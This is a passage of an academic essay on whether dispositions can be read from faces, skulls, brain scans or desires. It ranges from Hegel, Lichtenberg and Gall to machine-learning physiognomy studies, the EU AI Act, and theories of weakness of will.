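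Hegel says that such a capacity is only *gemeint*, using the German word in both its senses, "meant" and "merely supposed". We can keep qualifying our description of a supposed capacity without ever arriving at anything definite. An act is something definite, such as a murder, a theft or a brave deed, and others can say what it is. Hegel concludes that "the true being of a man is, on the contrary, his act".

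Hegel supports this with an example from Lichtenberg. If somebody tells a man that he certainly acts honestly, but that his face shows he is forcing himself and is "a rogue at heart", Lichtenberg says that any decent fellow, until the end of the world, will reply with a box on the ear. Hegel approves of the reply because the speaker has treated the face as the man's reality, and the blow shows that it is just a surface that somebody can hit. He adds that the proper reply to a skull-reader would be to break his skull.

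The blow is a good joke, but it doesn't refute the accusation, because it doesn't show whether the man is forcing himself to be honest. If anything, it is evidence that he has a quick temper. The better objection is that no amount of honest conduct could count against the accusation, as with Zopyrus's reading of Socrates. Lichtenberg contrasts the accusation with the judgment of a ship's captain who turns away an eager volunteer because his shoulders are too narrow. The captain is judging from the man's build what his body can do, and he could test that judgment by taking him to sea for a week.

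Hegel also explains how people can maintain such accusations despite contrary evidence. A trader says it always rains at the annual fair, and a housewife says it always rains when she dries her washing. On a fine day, they could insist that it really ought to be raining. Similarly, a skull-reader who meets a gentle man with a murderer's bump can say the man has the disposition but has never developed it. Hegel replies that the skull-reader contradicts himself, because the bump then indicates something real in one man and nothing real in the next.

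### Someone who is tempted and abstains

This argument goes too far if it implies that a disposition is not real unless it is acted on. Suppose a cashier who is behind with her rent is alone with an open till. She puts her hand on the banknotes, thinks about taking them, and closes the drawer. The next evening, her colleague closes the same drawer while thinking about dinner. Neither has stolen anything, but only the first was tempted, and a manager deciding which of them should work alone next month would want to know that.

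Hegel can answer that resisting temptation is an act. Closing the drawer after a struggle differs from closing it absent-mindedly, and the first cashier's "true being" includes the struggle. This is a fair answer, but he can only describe the difference between the two acts by mentioning her desire for the money. That desire was real although she did not act on it, and people in the beeper study likewise did not act on most of the desires they resisted.

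He seems to accept that a disposition can exist without being acted on. He describes facial expressions that accompany a deed as "checked and restrained action that stops in the individual", and he says that the mind largely controls its original dispositions. Something must exist to be restrained. So we can read his claim about true being as a claim about what a person should answer for. He is persuasive on that point, since the cashier has not stolen anything and nobody should treat her as if she had.

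His argument is also a good guide to evidence if we apply it to all of a person's acts, not only the act he is disposed to perform. The cashier might ask for a shift with a colleague, or tell a friend what nearly happened. A drinker who pours his whisky down the sink shows that he is tempted to drink. Such acts can support a claim about an inner tendency, and other acts could count against it. The man in Lichtenberg's exchange may be a rogue at heart, but his accuser cites only his face and would need evidence of this kind to support the charge.

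### Gall's counterbalancing organ

The Viennese physician Franz Joseph Gall, who founded phrenology around 1800, thought he could read character from the skull instead of the face. He held that the brain consists of separate organs, each responsible for a faculty or instinct, and listed 27 of them, including one for killing. According to Dagognet, Gall placed the intellect at the front, the passions in the middle and the oldest instincts, including sex, low down at the back. Gall believed that a stronger faculty has a larger organ and that the skull takes the shape of the brain beneath it, so the bumps on a head would show how strong each faculty was.

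Gall's opponents accused him of teaching that some people are born to murder. He replied that an organ produces only an inclination, which other organs, education and moral motives can counteract. This view of inclinations is sensible and close to what Cicero said about Stilpo, but it also let phrenologists explain away any failure. They could say that a gentle man with a large organ for killing also had a large organ of benevolence to counterbalance it, and that a murderer with a small organ for killing had been driven by another organ, such as the one for acquiring property.

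With 27 organs to choose from, a phrenologist would rarely lack an explanation for a gentle man with a large organ of murder. Suppose, to use invented figures, that ten of the other 26 organs could plausibly restrain the urge to kill, and that each is unusually large in one person in ten, independently of the rest. The chance that the man has at least one unusually large organ among the ten is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If he has none, the phrenologist can still appeal to a good upbringing.

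Counterbalancing is a reasonable idea, but a phrenologist needs evidence of it apart from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Gall's restraining organs were supposed to have bumps too, so he could have measured the bumps of all 27 organs, written down in advance how much each one counted, and then predicted a stranger's behaviour.

Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi ran roughly this test in *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (2018). They compared head shape in brain scans of more than 5,000 people with measures of their lives and abilities that stood in for Gall's faculties, and found no support for his claims. Phrenology therefore fails at the first step, from sign to disposition, so Gall's defence about inclinations and acts does not matter.

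The Czech essay *Duch je kost* ("Spirit is a bone") extends Hegel's objection beyond bones to inferences from genes and from activity in brain centres, on the grounds that what a person does is what matters in those cases too.

### Faces and machine learning

Researchers can now use machine learning to test the statistical claim that Lichtenberg thought nobody could establish. They give a program thousands of photographs with labels, such as "convicted" or "not convicted", and the program adjusts itself until it predicts the labels well. They then test it on photographs it has not seen. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* (2023) examines two such projects, one on criminality and one on sexual orientation, and places both in the pseudoscientific tradition of physiognomy. That history is relevant, especially because doctors and officials used physical measurements to justify treating whole groups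 as inferior. But unlike Gall's bumps, these programs did make successful predictions, so we also need to ask what they were detecting.

#### Criminality

For *Automated Inference on Criminality using Face Images* (2016), Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang collected identity photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55. They labelled 730 as criminals. The police had published photographs of 330 of these men in notices for wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied the rest. The photographs of the other 1,126 men came from the internet. The best program labelled about 89.5% of the photographs correctly. Wu and Zhang reported that the criminals had more curved upper lips, eyes slightly closer together, and a smaller angle between lines from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth.

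In *Physiognomy's New Clothes*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Margaret Mitchell and Alexander Todorov (2017) replied that smiling pulls the corners of the mouth apart and increases that angle, and that the non-criminals in the published examples seemed to be smiling faintly while the criminals frowned. If they are right, the program had learned some pathognomy. A man may look tense because of the occasion on which he was photographed, and his expression is then little evidence of his character. The two groups of photographs also came from different places, so the program could have picked up any difference in how they were chosen or taken. Lichtenberg made the same complaint about comparing sailors with students.

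Wu and Zhang answered that they had controlled for obvious expressions but not for faint ones. They wrote that their Chinese colleagues saw no smiles in the examples, only somewhat more relaxed faces. That concedes most of the point, because a relaxed face is also a passing expression. They also admitted that treating a court's conviction as the truth about who is a criminal had been a serious oversight.

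A conviction depends on police, witnesses and judges as well as on what the defendant did, and the defendant's face can influence those other people directly. In *Facial Trustworthiness Predicts Extreme Criminal-Sentencing Outcomes* (2015), John Paul Wilson and Nicholas Rule had volunteers rate photographs of convicted murderers in Florida. The volunteers rated those on death row as less trustworthy than those serving life sentences. The same pattern held among people who had received these sentences and were later exonerated by courts. Since these people had not committed the murders, a face may be linked to a sentence because of how others react to it.

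Wu and Zhang's reply also included a calculation that would have surprised many readers of the headlines. They took the program to flag 89% of criminals and 7% of other men, and put the share of criminals in China's population at 0.36%. Among 100,000 men, the program would correctly flag about 320 of the 360 criminals, and would also flag about 6,975 of the others. The probability that a flagged man is a criminal is

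320 ÷ (320 + 6,975) ≈ 4.4%

If the program worked as well on the street as it did on the collected photographs, guilty men would be about twelve times as common among those it flagged as in the population, but more than 95 of every 100 flagged men would be innocent. Even when the program flagged a man correctly, it would give no information about whether he was committing a crime at the time.

#### Sexual orientation

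Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018) used a much larger sample in *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images*. They took 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans from a dating website and labelled each person's orientation by the sex of the partners they were looking for. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the program picked out the gay man 81% of the time, and the equivalent figure for women was 71%. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw single photographs scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

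Sexual orientation is a disposition that is hard to fit with a strict reading of Hegel, since a gay man who has never had a partner is still gay. But the labels and photographs Wang and Kosinski used both came from things people had done. People had filled in dating profiles and chosen photographs to attract a certain kind of partner.

Wang and Kosinski reported that their program used both fixed features, such as the shape of the nose, and changeable ones, such as grooming. They suggested that hormones before birth might explain some of the differences in facial shape between gay and straight people. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell offered a simpler explanation. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that the two groups differed in make-up, glasses, facial hair and time spent outdoors. They also noted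 that people photograph themselves from different angles, and that camera height changes how large the jaw and nose look. They could pick out the lesbian in a pair of women 70% of the time using seven yes-or-no questions on subjects such as eyeshadow and hair length, compared with 71% for the program using a single photograph.

This comparison shows that styling could account for the result in women, but not that it did, because two methods can reach the same score from different information. John Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019) tested the question more directly, using a new set of dating photographs. A program given only heavily blurred images still scored 63% for men and 72% for women. Blurring removes most facial detail but leaves overall colour and brightness, so a program can evidently do fairly well without detailed facial features, though their shape might still improve its score.

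Wang and Kosinski defended their work as a warning. They argued that companies and governments already had the tools, and that gay people needed to know how much a photograph might reveal. A hostile government could use either a jaw or a beard as a clue, so the distinction hardly affects their warning. But it is very important to Lavater's claim, which was about the face's natural features, and to how well the program would work elsewhere. A person can shave off a beard, and the styles that distinguish gay from straight users of an American dating site may differ in another country or ten years later.

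The high scores also came from comparing one gay and one straight person at a time, which is easier than finding a minority in a crowd. Wang and Kosinski tested the harder task with five photographs of each of 1,000 men, 70 of whom were gay. Of the 100 men the program rated most likely to be gay, 47 were. A random choice of 100 would have included about seven, but the program was wrong about more than half of its selections.

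#### Personality and careers

For *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), Marius Guenzel, Shimon Kogan, Marina Niessner and Kelly Shue used an existing program to score about 96,000 people with MBA degrees on the Big Five personality traits from their LinkedIn photographs. The scores predicted the rank of the business school a person had attended, as well as their pay, seniority and job changes. The scores correlated only modestly with grades and test results, and Guenzel and colleagues found that they added about as much information about careers as those measures did.

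The outcomes here are things that happened to people over years, while the personality scores are rough guesses that the program makes along the way. Kachur and colleagues (2020) developed the method in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, training the program on photographs of volunteers who had filled in personality questionnaires. Its scores correlated with the questionnaire results at about 0.24 on average. With a correlation of that size, the program would correctly pick, for example, the more conscientious of two randomly chosen people about 58% of the time.

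We can estimate what this is worth for predicting how someone is behaving at a given moment. A person's trait level has a correlation of roughly 0.42 to 0.57 with their state at a single moment, on the figures given earlier for the Big Five. If the photograph is related to the momentary state only through the trait, and the questionnaire measures the trait perfectly, we can multiply the correlations:

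0.24 × 0.42 ≈ 0.10 and 0.24 × 0.57 ≈ 0.14

Squaring these correlations shows that the photograph accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation. An employer would learn almost nothing from a LinkedIn photograph about whether an applicant is being careful on a given afternoon.

The scores might still predict pay for reasons that have little to do with personality. Recruiters look at LinkedIn photographs too, and may prefer applicants who look conscientious. Someone from a wealthy family may have a better photographer and better contacts. Guenzel and colleagues adjust for race, age and attractiveness, among other things. This removes some of these explanations, but it can't rule out that recruiters react to the same look that the program measures. They describe the scores as potentially harder to manipulate than questionnaires, and rightly warn that using them in hiring raises concerns about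 discrimination and personal autonomy. If employers began to select people by such scores, the scores would predict careers even better, because they would help determine who was hired.

### The European rule on predicting offences

Lichtenberg wrote in his notebooks that if physiognomy became what Lavater expected, people would hang children before they had done the deeds that deserve the gallows. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits a milder version of this. Under Article 5(1)(d), nobody may sell, put into service or use an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their "personality traits and characteristics". Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person's life, such as their behaviour, health or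 finances.

The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaks it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A police force that used only Wu and Zhang's program to decide who was likely to offend would break the rule. Article 5(1)(g) separately prohibits systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their sexual orientation.

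Article 5(1)(d) exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, where that assessment already rests on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". Detectives who have fingerprints and a witness may therefore use software to help evaluate a suspect. According to the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, the ban also does not cover tools that work without profiling individuals, such as software that flags suspicious transactions by companies or uses known smuggling routes to predict where customs officers will find drugs.

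Hegel would have agreed with the reason given in the recitals, which say that, in line with the presumption of innocence, people in the Union should always be judged on "their actual behaviour". But the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a system that combines a personality score with a person's criminal record may fall outside it. In that case the Act treats the system as high-risk and regulates how police may use it. A criminal record is at least evidence of something the person did, though a past offence does not show that they are about to commit another.

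## The self-controlled and the weak-willed person

The AI Act's recitals say that people should be judged by what they do. This matters most when two people want the same thing and only one of them acts on it. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are at a wedding and both have to drive home. Each badly wants a third glass of wine but thinks it would be wrong to have one. Ruth asks for water, and Daniel takes the wine.

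If both guests wore wristbands that measured the desire for alcohol without error, we would have far better evidence than any face-reader ever had. But the two readings would be the same, so nobody could tell from them which guest was drinking.

### Aristotle's four kinds of character

Aristotle has a name for each of these guests. Book VII of *The Nicomachean Ethics* begins with a list of bad kinds of character that includes vice, whose opposite is virtue, and incontinence, whose opposite is continence. Ruth shows continence (*enkrateia* in Greek) that evening because she has a bad desire and acts well against it. Daniel shows incontinence (*akrasia*), or weakness of will, because he gives in to such a desire although he thinks he should not.

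Two more guests have to drive. Clara doesn't want any more wine. Victor wants another glass and takes it without misgivings, because he believes in enjoying every pleasure. Aristotle would call Clara temperate, which is a virtue, and Victor profligate, which is a vice. He writes that temperate and continent people both refuse to act against reason for the sake of bodily pleasure, but only continent people have bad desires. Profligate and incontinent people both pursue such pleasures, but only profligate people do so on principle. Aristotle points out that nobody can be both temperate and continent if continence requires strong and bad appetites.

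| | Wants the wine | Thinks it wrong to drink it | Drinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara (temperate) | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth (continent) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Daniel (weak-willed) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Victor (profligate) | Yes | No | Yes |

An observer who had only the wristband readings could pick out Clara, whose reading is zero. An observer who also knew what the guests thought about drinking could pick out Victor too, but still couldn't tell Ruth from Daniel, because they have the same desire and the same opinion of it.

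Their behaviour at other times is more informative. Aristotle compares vice to a chronic disease such as dropsy, and weakness of will to epilepsy, which comes in attacks. He also says that weak-willed people regret what they have done, while self-indulgent people stand by it. Daniel may feel ashamed the next morning and refuse wine at the next three weddings, but Victor will do neither.

Aristotle also has a theory about what goes wrong in Daniel's mind as he reaches for the glass. He thought passion affects people much as drink does. A drunk man can mutter the verses of Empedocles without taking in what they mean, and Daniel can say "I shouldn't" without fully grasping it. This describes many lapses well, but not the one J. L. Austin describes in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008). At a college dinner, the ice cream is divided into one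 segment per person, and Austin takes two, without snatching them or wolfing them down. He writes that people often give in to temptation calmly and "even with finesse".

### Davidson and the better judgement

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that anyone acts as Daniel seems to. He says that nobody who believes a better course is open to him will continue on his present one. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare similarly thought that someone who appears to act against his own judgement either can't help it or doesn't really hold the judgement. Donald Davidson was certain that people do act against their own judgement, and in a 1970 essay he tried to explain how they can.

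On Davidson's definition, a person acts incontinently if he does something intentionally, believes he could do something else instead, and judges that the other thing would be better, all things considered. The puzzle comes from two principles that he also accepts, where a and b are any two options:

- If someone wants to do a more than b, and believes he is free to do either, then he will do a if he does either of them intentionally.
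- If someone judges that it would be better to do a than b, then he wants to do a more than b.

If Daniel judges that drinking water would be better than drinking wine, the second principle implies that he wants to drink water more. The first principle then implies that he will drink water, but he drinks wine.

Davidson's solution is that Daniel has not made the judgement that the second principle requires. He compares reasons for acting with evidence about the weather. A falling barometer makes rain likely, and a red sky in the evening makes a dry day likely. Both can be true on the same evening, so nobody can conclude from the barometer alone that it will rain. Similarly, the drive home counts in favour of water and the taste counts in favour of wine. Davidson writes such judgements in the form

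pf(a is better than b, r)

which means that reason r makes a better than b *prima facie*, or as far as r goes. Daniel can replace r with e, everything he considers relevant, and still judge that water comes out ahead. This is his all-things-considered judgement, but it remains a judgement about where his reasons point. The unconditional judgement, "water is better", is a further step, and Daniel never takes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares him to the detective Hercule Poirot, who can think that all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard without concluding that Mustard is guilty.

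Daniel therefore doesn't contradict himself, but Davidson considers him irrational because he violates what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which is to do whatever one judges best given all the available relevant reasons. Daniel has a reason to drink the wine, since he likes it, but in his own judgment he has no good enough reason to drink it rather than abstain.

Davidson also separates weakness of will from indulgence. In one of his examples, a man remembers in bed that he hasn't brushed his teeth. He decides that, everything considered, it would be better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush them is too strong, so he gets up and does his duty against his better judgement.

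Michael Bratman objects to Davidson with the example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he needs to get up early with a clear head. When a friend asks how he can think it best to drink, Sam replies that he thinks it would be best to abstain but is drinking anyway. Davidson has to say that Sam has not really concluded that abstaining is best. But the only sign of this is that Sam is drinking, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. Davidson's account seems right for people who never quite make up their minds, but not for Sam, who has concluded that he should abstain.

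Alfred Mele rejects the close tie between judging and wanting. He argues that a desire can be much stronger than the person thinks its object deserves, for instance because the reward is close. This makes Sam's behaviour easy to explain. But if the strongest desire determines what a person does, it is harder to say how Sam differs from someone acting under compulsion.

If Davidson is right, a device that detected unconditional judgements would improve on the wristband, because it would show what Daniel was about to do. If Bratman and Mele are right, the device would give the wrong answer for Sam, and an observer would need to know how strongly he wants to stop as well as how strongly he wants to drink.

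### Frankfurt's addicts

Harry Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires for things, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves him to act.

Frankfurt describes two drug addicts with the same addiction. The unwilling addict hates his craving. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to determine what he does. He struggles as hard as he can, but his craving still leads him to take the drug. The willing addict is happy with his craving and would try to renew it if it began to fade.

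Both men take the drug, so an observer who knew about the desire and the act might still not know whether the person endorses what he is doing. Frankfurt thinks this matters for responsibility. Neither addict has a free will, because his craving would make him take the drug whether or not he wanted it to. But the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, since he has made the desire his own, and Frankfurt holds that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

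Frankfurt also imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand them better, but doesn't want to act on it. If he got his wish, he would have a real craving that he fully intended not to satisfy.

Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire. The unwilling addict has a craving and a wish to be rid of it, and it isn't obvious why the wish should be more his own than the craving. If the answer is that he endorses the wish, then that endorsement needs explaining too.

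Frankfurt stipulates that his unwilling addict's craving prevails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a disagreement about whether real addicts are like him. Nick Heather argues that addiction is a special kind of weak will, in which people repeatedly act against both their present judgement and their earlier resolutions. Edmund Henden argues that many addicts are not weak-willed at all, because they put as much effort into abstaining as would normally be enough to succeed at a task. He adds that addicts often take drugs out of habit, even when they no longer enjoy them.

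### Holton on resolutions

Richard Holton argues that weakness of will, as most people understand it, is giving up a resolution too easily, rather than acting against one's judgement. A resolution is an intention someone forms in order to hold out against desires they expect to have later.

Suppose Daniel resolved at breakfast to stop after two drinks, because he knew he would want a third by ten o'clock. At ten, he tells himself that the road will be empty and that he has eaten a large meal. A third drink now seems to him the best choice, so he doesn't act against his judgement in taking it, and he isn't weak-willed by Davidson's definition. Holton would still call him weak-willed, because he dropped the resolution in response to the desire it was meant to defeat.

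Some people have good reason to break a resolution. Somebody who plans to run on Tuesday evening and breaks a leg that morning shows no weakness by staying at home. For Holton, whether a person is weak-willed depends on whether it was reasonable to change the plan, and an observer can't settle that just by measuring desires. Aristotle makes a similar point about Neoptolemus, a character in Sophocles's *Philoctetes*, who agrees to deceive a sick man and then cannot go through with it. Neoptolemus gives up the plan partly because he takes pleasure in telling the truth, but Aristotle does not call him incontinent, because that pleasure is noble.

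Alison McIntyre points out that the older view, on which acting against one's judgement is the great failure, gives people an odd incentive to rationalise. Daniel escapes the charge of irrationality if he persuades himself that the third glass is fine. She thinks he would usually do better to drink it and admit that he shouldn't. She also thinks that breaking a resolution can show weakness without being irrational. In one of Holton's examples, someone resolves to go without water for two days just to see what it feels like. If he gives in and drinks, he has failed to control himself, but it would be more foolish to hold out whatever the consequences.

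Holton thinks people keep their resolutions by not reopening the question. If Ruth reconsiders the third glass at ten o'clock, she will do so while she badly wants it. He also thinks that keeping a resolution takes effort, and that willpower tires with use like a muscle. Experiments on this tiring, which psychologists call ego depletion, seemed to support him, but researchers increasingly doubt those results. His point about not reopening the question doesn't depend on willpower working this way, because a person could keep a resolution through habit or skill, with little effort.

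### Whether self-control can mask a disposition

Suppose that for 20 years Ruth has wanted a third drink at every party she drove to, and has never taken one. Philosophers disagree about whether she is disposed to take it, because her self-control is part of her, unlike packing, which masks a glass's fragility from outside.

Sungho Choi argues that a thing's own make-up cannot mask or fink its dispositions. On his view, if Ruth's character always stops her from drinking, she isn't disposed to drink in those circumstances. He thinks that if we allowed internal masks, we would have to accept absurd dispositions. For example, we could say that a rubber ball is fragile but its elasticity masks the fragility.

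Randolph Clarke defends the idea of internal masks with a story from his childhood. During a game of American football, he broke clear of the defenders and ran towards the goal, but dropped the ball before he got there. He says he was able to score, but his tendency to drop the ball while running masked that ability. Lauren Ashwell's example is a poisonous berry with an indigestible skin. People can swallow it safely while the skin is intact, but it seems odd to say that peeling it would make it poisonous.

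In *Superficial dispositionalism* (2010), Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones, at least if they also think that standard examples of dispositions depend only on the object itself. The case is strongest where the internal obstacle works in the same way as an external one. A berry with poisonous flesh is harmless for the same reason whether it has an indigestible skin or is inside an indigestible capsule. Choi's side can reply that only the flesh is poisonous, not the whole berry. It is harder to say that a part of Ruth is disposed to drink but Ruth herself is not, unless one divides the soul into parts as Plato did.

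How long the obstacle lasts may matter too. In *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, Handfield and Bird reject the idea that people who make mistakes in addition are still disposed to follow the rule, but have other tendencies that mask the disposition. Their reason is that at least some of these tendencies are both internal and relatively permanent. By the same reasoning, a passing fear of the police could mask Ruth's disposition to drink, but 20 years of settled self-control would mean that she lacked the disposition.

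If wanting something just is being disposed to get it, Choi's view implies that Ruth never wants the third glass, since she is never disposed to take it. She would then be temperate like Clara, and nobody who always resisted could be continent. This is hard to believe, because Ruth spends every party thinking about the wine. Ashwell defends this theory of desire by appealing to internal masks, which allow Ruth to have the disposition without ever acting on it. Choi can instead say that desire is not a disposition to act, or that it includes dispositions Ruth does show, such as the disposition to look at the bottle.

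So if an observer reads Ruth's wristband and writes "disposed to drink before driving", the description is right according to Clarke and Ashwell but wrong according to Choi. "Wants to drink" is a safer description. The prediction that she will drink is wrong on any of these views.

### How often people resist

The beeper study by Hofmann and colleagues gives some idea of how many people are like Ruth and how many are like Daniel. The participants lived in or near Würzburg, Germany. Their average age was 25, and nearly three quarters were students. A device signalled them seven times a day, at random moments within a 14-hour period, and they answered 92% of the signals. They rated the strength of any desire they had felt in the last half hour on a scale from 0 to 7, and how much it conflicted with their other goals.

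Participants acted on 17% of the desires they resisted. The reports therefore include roughly 2,700 cases like Ruth's, in which somebody resisted successfully, and 570 like Daniel's, in which somebody resisted and gave in, a ratio of nearly five to one. But some of the 570 may not show weakness of will in Davidson's sense, because the study recorded conflict with personal goals, not what people judged best all things considered. A dieter, for example, can decide that a slice of wedding cake is worth breaking the diet for.

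Hofmann and colleagues found that strong desires were no more likely than weak ones to conflict with people's goals, and that people were about equally likely to resist either. When people did not resist a desire, its strength made no difference to whether they acted on it. They acted on 71% of the unresisted desires they rated "irresistible", almost the same as the 70% average for all unresisted desires. Strength helped to predict behaviour only when people were resisting.

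Desires that conflicted with people's goals were not weaker on average, as they should have been if desires weakened when people disapproved of them. This fits Mele's view that how strongly people want something need not match how good they judge it to be. It doesn't refute Davidson's second principle, because that principle compares two desires and the study measured only one. Ruth, for example, could want the wine very much and want to stay sober even more.

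Participants rated 6.3% of their desires "irresistible", but they could evidently resist many of those. A companion paper on the same reports, *What People Desire, Feel Conflicted About, and Try to Resist*, found that desires for tobacco and alcohol were the weakest on average, and desires for sleep and sex the strongest. Smokers may light up before the craving grows, in which case a weak desire reported at a random moment is poor evidence that someone is not addicted.

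Hofmann and colleagues found that people who scored well above average on a self-control questionnaire resisted about 35% of their desires, compared with 42% for people who scored well below average, and were no better at resisting when they tried. The high scorers also had weaker desires and fewer conflicts between desires and goals. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, likewise describes such people as having fewer of these conflicts rather than as unusually good at resisting.

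Many people with a reputation for self-control may therefore be closer to Clara than to Ruth, or may have learned to leave the party before ten. A spotless record is not good evidence that someone is fighting strong temptations. *Self-control in daily life*, a later study of the strategies people use to resist temptation, found that the strategies worked about equally well and that combining several was especially effective.

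Alcohol and the presence of other people also affected whether participants acted on their desires. Resisting a desire usually lowered the chance that they acted on it by about 50 percentage points, but when they were very drunk, resisting lowered the chance only from 66% to 55%. Very drunk participants also reported stronger desires, but the figures for them rest on few reports, since participants were sober about 92% of the time. If Ruth got very drunk and reached for her car keys, Ashwell could say that the alcohol had removed a mask, and Choi could say that it had changed Ruth. Participants acted on 26% of the desires they resisted when alone and 18% when other people were present. But they were less likely to resist if somebody nearby was already doing what they wanted to do.

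These results all depend on what participants noticed and chose to report. Hofmann and colleagues asked about deliberate resistance, so somebody who ordered water out of habit would not have counted as resisting. Some participants may have given in after filling in the questionnaire, and others may have been too embarrassed to admit giving in. Being asked about their desires seven times a day may also have led people to notice and resist desires they would otherwise have acted on without thinking. Participants may also have used the strength scale differently, with one person giving a 5 to a desire that another would have given a 7. The analysis reduces this problem by comparing each person's ratings with that person's own average, but it can't show whether Ruth's craving for wine is as strong as Daniel's.

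## Brain scans and genes as signs of a violent tendency

The participants in the beeper study could hide a desire or fail to notice one. A brain scan doesn't depend on what people report, but even a scan that suggests a tendency to violence doesn't show that the person has acted on it. In 2005 James Fallon, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Irvine, found that his own scan resembled those of psychopathic killers, although he had no history of violence.

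In *Am I A Psychopath?*, an excerpt from his 2013 book, Fallon writes that he had been analysing scans of psychopathic murderers on and off for a decade. He thought the scans shared a pattern of low activity in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes that scientists associate with self-control and empathy. His laboratory was also studying Alzheimer's disease and had scanned members of his family as healthy controls. The last scan in the family pile looked like the most abnormal of the murderers' scans. Fallon suspected a mix-up, asked a technician to break the code that hid the names, and learned that the scan was his own.

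The PET scans showed how much glucose each part of the brain was using. Fallon's showed little activity in the orbital cortex, just above the eye sockets. He then had genetic tests, and in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Neuroscientist Who Discovered He Was a Psychopath* he says they found "high-risk alleles for aggression, violence and low empathy". An allele is a version of a gene.

Much of this story rests on Fallon's word. Salon's *This is your brain on murder* (2014) describes his studies of murderers' scans as unpublished and his finding as anecdotal. He avoided releasing his psychopathy test scores but said they were just short of the cutoff. Accounts of the discovery also differ. In the book he comes across the scan by chance, but ABA Journal's *Neuroscientist Learns He Has the Genetic Makings of a ‘Born Killer’* reports that he checked the family's scans after his mother told him about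 accused murderers among his ancestors. Smithsonian Magazine gives the number of these ancestors as seven and the ABA Journal as eight, while Fallon says in a documentary transcript from Macmillan that there were at least 16. The number hardly affects what he inherited, because such distant ancestors contribute so little. One of them, Thomas Cornell, was hanged in 1673, and an ancestor ten generations back contributes on average about a thousandth of a person's genes.

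Fallon first thought he might have been wrong to link these brain areas to psychopathy. After the genetic tests and further reading, he decided that he was a "pro-social psychopath", someone who lacks real empathy but mostly keeps to the rules. He said that he liked power and manipulating people, and that he never let his grandchildren win games. He credited a loving childhood with protecting him, and said that pride had made him try to behave better since the discovery.

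Fallon's answer is much like Socrates' reply to Zopyrus and has the same weakness. Many grandfathers with unremarkable brains hate losing, and Fallon was looking for signs of psychopathy when he described himself. Descriptions of his character by people who had not heard about the scan would be better evidence.

However, Zopyrus claimed to see lust, which reason might restrain, whereas Fallon's scan showed low activity in regions that are supposed to restrain urges. If low activity there meant that a man could not control himself, Fallon's decades of self-control would be evidence against that reading of the scan. Fallon could reply that he rarely had violent urges to control. But then the scan would be a sign only of weak restraint, and he would need other evidence that he tended towards violence.

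If Fallon described himself accurately, his case refutes the claim that everyone with this pattern is violent. It doesn't show how common the pattern is among peaceful people, which is needed to interpret such a scan. Salon reports that Fallon once picked out the scans of 30 murderers from a mixed collection without knowing whose they were. Suppose he could always recognize a murderer's scan by this pattern, but, to use invented figures, one peaceful man in 100 also has it and one man in 10,000 is a murderer. There would then be about 100 peaceful men with the pattern for every murderer.

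### Reverse inference

Fallon inferred a lack of empathy and self-control from low activity in brain regions that other research had connected with those abilities. Poldrack calls this *reverse inference* in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). In a typical experiment, researchers give people a task that involves a mental process, such as reading, and see which areas of the brain become active. In a reverse inference, they see an active area and conclude that the process is taking place. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, because other processes may activate the same area. The activity can still be good evidence of the process if the area is *selective*, meaning that it is active much more often when the process is taking place than when it isn't.

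Poldrack tested this with Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. He searched a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, each contrasting brain activity under two conditions. He counted how many concerned language and how many found activity in a cube 20 mm wide in this area.

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

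The area was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons, or 19.1%, and in 199 of the 2,353 others, or 8.5%. Suppose a researcher thinks before looking at the scan that there is a 50% chance that a task involves language. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after seeing activity is

P(language | active) = (0.191 × 0.5) ÷ (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5) ≈ 0.69

The evidence has raised the odds from even to about 2.3 to 1. This multiplier is called the Bayes factor, and by a common convention anything between 1 and 3 is weak evidence. The result also depends on the starting probability. Language comparisons made up 27% of the database, and a researcher who started from that figure would end at 45%, because only 166 of the 365 comparisons that activated this language area involved language.

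Fallon relied on *low* activity, and in this database a lack of activity was even weaker evidence than activity. It would lower a starting probability of 50% only to about 47%, because the area was usually inactive in language comparisons too. This figure doesn't apply to Fallon's scan, because he looked at a region's overall glucose use, not at a change between two conditions. But he still needed to know how often low activity occurs in people with the trait and in people without it.

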